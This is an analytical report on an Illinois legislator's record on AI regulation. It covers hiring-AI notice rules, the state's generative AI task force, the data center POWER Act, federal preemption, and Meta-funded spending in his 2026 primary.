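HB 3773 requires the Department of Human Rights to adopt rules on when and how employers give notice. The department discussed a draft with interested groups shortly before the law took effect, as Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025) recounts. Under that draft, according to the law firm Ogletree, employers would have had to give notice whenever AI played a part in a covered decision, whether or not it led to discrimination. The notice would have named the product, its purpose, the data it collects, the jobs and decisions affected, and a contact for questions. Employers would also have had to keep records for four years.

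This is far more than the Video Interview Act requires. An applicant who knows a product's name can look up its maker, other people's complaints and any lawsuits, which is hard to do from a sentence about "general types of characteristics".

The Illinois Department of Human Rights formally proposed rules on 15 May 2026, scheduling a hearing for 10 June and setting a 29 June deadline for comments (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). The rules would have required notice to job applicants as well as employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That would have settled the question about the word "employee", at least until an employer challenged the rules in court.

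On 2 June the department withdrew the proposal. It said it needed to work with other state agencies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026). It also canceled the hearing but kept accepting comments. No new proposal seems to have followed.

The duty to give notice remains in force, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Cautious employers can use the withdrawn rules as a template. But for now the department has no rule to cite against an employer that just puts a line about AI in the staff handbook and argues that it has complied.

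### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government was abandoning disparate impact while Illinois was writing it into its statutes. In Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to reconsider their use of the theory. The Justice Department then concluded that holding employers liable for effects without evidence of intent is constitutionally doubtful. On 4 June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission announced that it would neither start nor continue lawsuits based on disparate impact, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Disparate Impact Divergent Paths* (2026).

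None of this changes HB 3773, which is state law, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves under federal law. But someone in Illinois who wants a government agency to pursue such a claim now has to rely on the state. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *IDHR, State Senator Adriane Johnson Announce Legislation to Strengthen Anti-Discrimination Protections* (2026) cited the erosion of federal protections as a reason for the bill that became the Civil Rights Safeguard Act. An employer might also use the Justice Department's reasoning to challenge a state law, by arguing that liability for effects alone violates the Constitution.

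Barnes & Thornburg, which advises employers, warns that companies operating in several states will face a patchwork of requirements. That complaint is fair for notice rules, which can differ by state, but weaker for discrimination, because federal law has recognized disparate impact since *Griggs*. Christlieb and colleagues, who also write for employers, concede that the theory isn't new. HB 3773 probably changes most for businesses with fewer than 15 employees, which are exempt from the federal employment statute and are also the least able to test the software they buy.

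The federal retreat may do more practical harm by cutting off data. In 2026 the commission proposed to stop requiring large employers to report the demographic makeup of their workforces, which the Illinois department uses when it investigates complaints. Attorney General Kwame Raoul and 21 counterparts objected, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026). The figures cover a company's employees but not the applicants its software turned away, so they were never ideal for this purpose. But the 2021 reporting rule, which was supposed to collect data on those applicants, has produced none, and the four-year record-keeping requirement in the department's 2025 draft is not yet a rule.

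## The task force, data centers and federal preemption

Andrade's own AI bills dealt mainly with software that evaluates job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators turned to generative AI and later to the data centers that run it. Andrade signed on to other members' bills on both subjects.

### The generative AI task force

Abdelnasser Rashid filed HB 3563 on 17 February 2023, and Andrade and three other Democrats joined as co-sponsors on 23 February. The cybersecurity committee, which Andrade had created, approved the bill 13 to 0. The House passed it 109 to 0 and the Senate 54 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3563* (2023). The lack of opposition is unsurprising because the bill only commissioned a study.

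The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0451* gave the task force 22 seats. Legislative leaders of both parties filled four and state agencies filled six. The governor filled the other twelve, with two each for teachers, principals, cybersecurity experts, AI experts, business associations and unions. The members had to hold at least five public meetings around the state and report by the end of 2024. Their duties included recommending consumer protections and model policies for schools, and assessing how generative AI would affect jobs, civil rights, public services and cybersecurity.

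Andrade did not sit on the task force. The only legislators among the 22 members were Rashid and Senator Robert Peters, who co-chaired it, and Senator Win Stoller. Another member was Tyler Diers, who in 2019 had explained the Illinois Chamber of Commerce's objections to automatic deletion of interview videos. By then he worked for TechNet, an association of technology companies.

The task force first met in June 2024, ten months after the law took effect, and held its fifth meeting in mid-November. Its invited speakers came from universities, schools, state government, a research institute, a union federation and advocacy groups. None came from an AI company, although the task force's members included employees of IBM and a smaller AI firm.

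### What the task force recommended

The December report of the Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force (2024) listed Andrade's Video Interview Act among the state's achievements and described it as "protecting job applicants from algorithmic biases". That description is too generous, since the Act doesn't prohibit biased software.

**Work.** The task force relied on forecasts from 2022 and 2023, including a Goldman Sachs estimate that two-thirds of jobs in the United States and Europe were exposed to some automation by AI. Exposure ran as high as 46% in administrative and legal work, against 6% in construction. These figures measure how much of the work AI might do, not how many people will lose their jobs. The members wanted Illinois to:

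- ban employers from using surveillance to monitor union organizing, or AI to predict workers' behavior
- make employers disclose any other surveillance of their staff
- stop public agencies from relying on software alone to decide who gets benefits
- make vendors and developers jointly liable with employers

The last proposal would have filled a gap in HB 3773, which imposes duties on employers but not on the companies that build the software.

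On civil rights, the task force went much further than Andrade had. It recommended independent audits before and after a system goes into use, with published results, and a private right of action for people harmed by an automated decision. It also wanted the law to require notice of how a system weights its inputs, which vendors would probably have resisted. A job applicant would then learn, for example, how much smiling counts in a video interview, which the Video Interview Act doesn't require employers to reveal.

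The members also called for a human decision-maker with authority to overturn the software's result. That is a better test than the word "solely" in the 2021 reporting rule. They also urged a law requiring anyone who knowingly circulates a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image of a real person) in the weeks before an election to label it. Twenty states already had laws on election deepfakes, but three Illinois bills had failed.

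To protect consumers, the task force wanted companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot that a reasonable person would take for a human. It also proposed that companies get consent before selling personal data and remove identifying details from the data they use to train models.

The task force asked the State Board of Education to issue guidance on AI and recommended a permanent council of educators to advise the board. It also proposed adding deepfakes to the School Code's definition of cyberbullying.

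The task force's members added the environment to the subjects the legislature had assigned them. They asked the state to develop standard measures of data centers' energy and water use and to review the tax incentives it gives data centers. Citing University of California research, they wrote that a single prompt can use about 500 milliliters of cooling water, the amount in a 16.9-ounce bottle. In August 2025, however, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.26 milliliters, nearly 2,000 times less. Google counted only the water its data centers consume, not the water used to generate their electricity, but that is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

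Some of the task force's ideas have become law. In 2025 Illinois required the State Board of Education to produce guidance on AI and extended its cyberbullying rules to certain deepfakes. It also banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, which goes beyond the disclosure the task force had recommended for chatbots. The task force's call to extend civil rights law to AI was partly out of date when it was published, because Governor Pritzker had signed HB 3773 four months earlier. The Civil Rights Safeguard Act of 2026 then covered lending as well. HB 3773 does not require audits or disclosure of weights. The state has acted on data center tax incentives, but not through legislation.

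### The attempt to keep the task force going

In February 2025 Rashid filed HB 3646, which would have required the task force to meet as often as necessary and report periodically. The original law sets no date for the task force to dissolve, but it requires only one report. Andrade did not sponsor the new bill. The House passed it 111 to 0 on 11 April 2025, and it went to the Senate's Executive Committee.

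The Illinois House Democrats then announced in a press release for Rashid that the Senate had voted to extend the task force and that the bill "now heads to the governor's desk". But the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *HB3646* (2025), shows that the Senate twice extended the committee's deadline and on 2 June sent the bill back to its Committee on Assignments, with no committee or floor vote. The record is much more likely to be right, because a Senate vote would have left a tally. Someone may have written the release in advance, expecting the bill to pass in the session's last days.

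### The data center bill

Andrade chairs the Illinois General Assembly's three-member House Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Subcommittee. The other members are Anthony DeLuca, a Democrat, and Jeff Keicher, a Republican. Andrade's most prominent AI measure of 2026, a bill to regulate data centers, went to the Executive Committee instead.

Robyn Gabel, the Illinois House majority leader, filed HB 5513 on 6 February 2026, and Andrade joined as a co-sponsor on 13 February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5513* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill had 26 sponsors by late May, all Democrats. On 10 March, the Illinois House Democrats announced that Andrade "has introduced" the bill and quoted him calling it "my bill". His official biography also credits him with introducing it. In another version of the release, the House Democrats wrote more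 accurately that he "is sponsoring" the bill, but they kept the quotation.

HB 5513, known as the POWER Act, covers "hyperscale" data centers, the very large ones that run AI and cloud services. Its main terms were these:

- **Energy:** Operators would pay for their own power supply and get it from renewable sources. They would have to meet strict building energy codes and report their energy use to the state's utility regulator every year.
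- **Water:** Operators would report their water use quarterly and plan for shortages. They would also need a water permit, which would involve public hearings and renewal every five years.
- **Communities:** Developers would assess a project's cumulative effects, give public notice and sign agreements on local benefits. The bill would ban nondisclosure agreements.
- **Fees:** Operators would pay annual fees based on their peak electricity demand.

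The POWER Act is far stricter than the task force's proposal for reporting guidelines. The Illinois Environmental Council sent speakers to the task force and then campaigned for the act.

The bill did not pass in the spring session. It had gone through four hearings, according to *POWER Act data center regulation won’t move forward this spring* (Hytrek, 2026). Witnesses described the strain data centers put on the grid and water supplies, but others warned that onerous rules could drive developers out of Illinois and cost towns tax revenue. Gabel said talks would continue over the summer, and the bill could have come up again in the fall. In *Lawmakers Fail to Pass POWER Act While Continuing Big Tech Tax Incentives*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said advocates would bring the measures back in the next session.

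Gabel also wanted to suspend the tax incentives that Illinois has offered data centers since 2019. At least 27 centers had received benefits worth an estimated $983 million over their lifetimes, according to Hytrek. The budget bill did not suspend the incentives, but Pritzker told the state's commerce department, DCEO, to stop processing new agreements from 1 July 2026, according to the accounting firm PwC. A governor can reverse such an instruction without the legislature's approval.

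### Andrade on protection and growth

Andrade made his most general statement on AI policy in the data center announcement. He said the state must "strike a balance between lowering costs and supporting the industries of tomorrow". He added that Illinois could benefit from AI, but that communities needed a say and companies should cover the costs of building and running their data centers.

This resembles his position in 2019, when he wanted applicants to know about AI in hiring but did not want to prohibit it. In both cases he accepted the industry's growth and asked for conditions on it, but the later conditions were much heavier. An employer can comply with the Video Interview Act in a few sentences, whereas the POWER Act would make a company finance its own electricity supply. Andrade presented both as moderate, so his use of the word "balance" is weak evidence of how strict he thinks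 regulation should be. His support for particular bills is better evidence, although co-sponsoring one of them took little effort.

The costs he referred to in the 2026 statement were groceries, utilities and housing. He did not discuss discrimination, the subject of HB 3773, or whether AI systems themselves are safe.

### Federal preemption

Andrade seems to have made no public statement on federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and the data center releases do not mention it. His colleagues' views are not a guide to his. Stapleton (2026), in *New Illinois ‘AI Cabinet’ could protect residents, rep says*, reported that Keicher, a Republican on Andrade's subcommittee, cautiously supported an advisory cabinet on AI that Pritzker created in September 2026, but warned of regulatory overreach.

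In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it could force models to produce false results. Andrade's HB 3773 is open to the same criticism because it also makes unequal effects unlawful. The order called for a bill in Congress that would preempt state AI laws but exempt most rules on data center infrastructure. The POWER Act would therefore probably have been safer from that bill than HB 3773.

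An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress can displace one by statute and a court can strike one down. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and some other states were regulating AI more. On 6 July 2026 Pritzker signed an AI safety law modeled on those of California and New York. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, quoted him as saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation".

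Illinois officials have also asked for federal rules. Attorney General Kwame Raoul joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate AI while preserving states' power to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). After Democrats won control of Congress in November, Pritzker proposed a federal framework on privacy, AI safety and data centers (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, 2026).

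Such a framework would threaten Andrade's laws if Congress barred states from going beyond the federal requirements, rather than setting a minimum that states could exceed. For example, if Congress set a minimum requirement that employers tell applicants when AI scores them, Illinois could also keep its ban on discriminatory effects. If states couldn't add to that requirement, employers could argue that they owe applicants only the federal notice.

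A federal law that preempted only state laws about AI might displace HB 3773 but leave the Civil Rights Safeguard Act in force, because the 2026 act covers every kind of employment criterion. In that case, a rejected applicant could still challenge hiring software under the act's general rule from January 2027, but the employer would no longer have to give the notice that HB 3773 requires.

As of early December 2026, Congress seems to have passed no law that displaces state AI laws, and HB 3773 remains in force.

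### Meta's spending and the 2026 primary

On 17 March 2026 Andrade lost the Democratic primary to Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, by 55.7 to 44.3 percent. Alvelo-Rivera had been executive director of the Latino Union of Chicago, a workers' organization, according to Ballotpedia's *Miguel Alvelo Rivera*.

Andrade had the support of Making Our Tomorrow, a committee funded by Facebook's owner, Meta. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, which compiles state filings, lists Meta as the committee's only donor, with a single gift of $750,000. Illinois law lets such committees spend without limit but forbids them to coordinate with candidates. The table shows the committee's dates beside those of the data center bill.

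| Date in 2026 | Data center bill | Meta's committee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Gabel files HB 5513 | |
| 11 February | | Committee registers with the state |
| 12 February | | Meta gives $750,000 |
| 13 February | Andrade joins as a co-sponsor | |
| 18 February | | First recorded spending |
| 9 March | | Last recorded spending, for a total of $561,032 |
| 10 March | Andrade announces the bill | |
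| 17 March | | Three of its four candidates lose, including Andrade |
| 31 May | Spring session ends without a vote on the bill | |

The filing data do not divide the $561,000 by candidate, but other figures put an upper limit on Andrade's share. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026) lists $230,000 for Paul Kendrick and $172,000 for Adam Braun, which leaves about $159,000. The committee also backed Aja Kearney, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, so Andrade's share was probably well below that. IPM Newsroom put the committee's total at about $750,000, so the committee may have spent more on him in the last week.

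Two other committees spent far more on his race. By 13 March, according to Miller, one funded by the betting company DraftKings had spent $364,000 supporting Andrade and opposing Alvelo-Rivera. Common Ground Collective, fronted by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks, had spent another $346,000. Much of its criticism was that Alvelo-Rivera hadn't voted in some elections. AI was at most a small part of the outside campaign for Andrade.

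There is little evidence that Meta backed Andrade because he would go easy on AI companies. The day after Meta's donation, he signed on to the POWER Act, which would regulate the kind of data centers Meta builds, and he promoted it a week before the primary. He may have wanted voters to see him standing up to technology companies while one of them was paying for his advertising, but nothing confirms that.

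Meta also had interests in Springfield, the state capital, besides AI. On the day of the committee's first recorded spending, Pritzker proposed a fee on social media companies that would raise about $200 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026). The committee's registered purpose, to support candidates and communities, doesn't indicate which issue mattered most to Meta. The spending shows that Meta preferred Andrade to his opponent, but it doesn't show that he shared the company's views on AI.

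Andrade keeps his seat until the next General Assembly convenes on 13 January 2027. Any bill that the current legislature hasn't passed by then will lapse.
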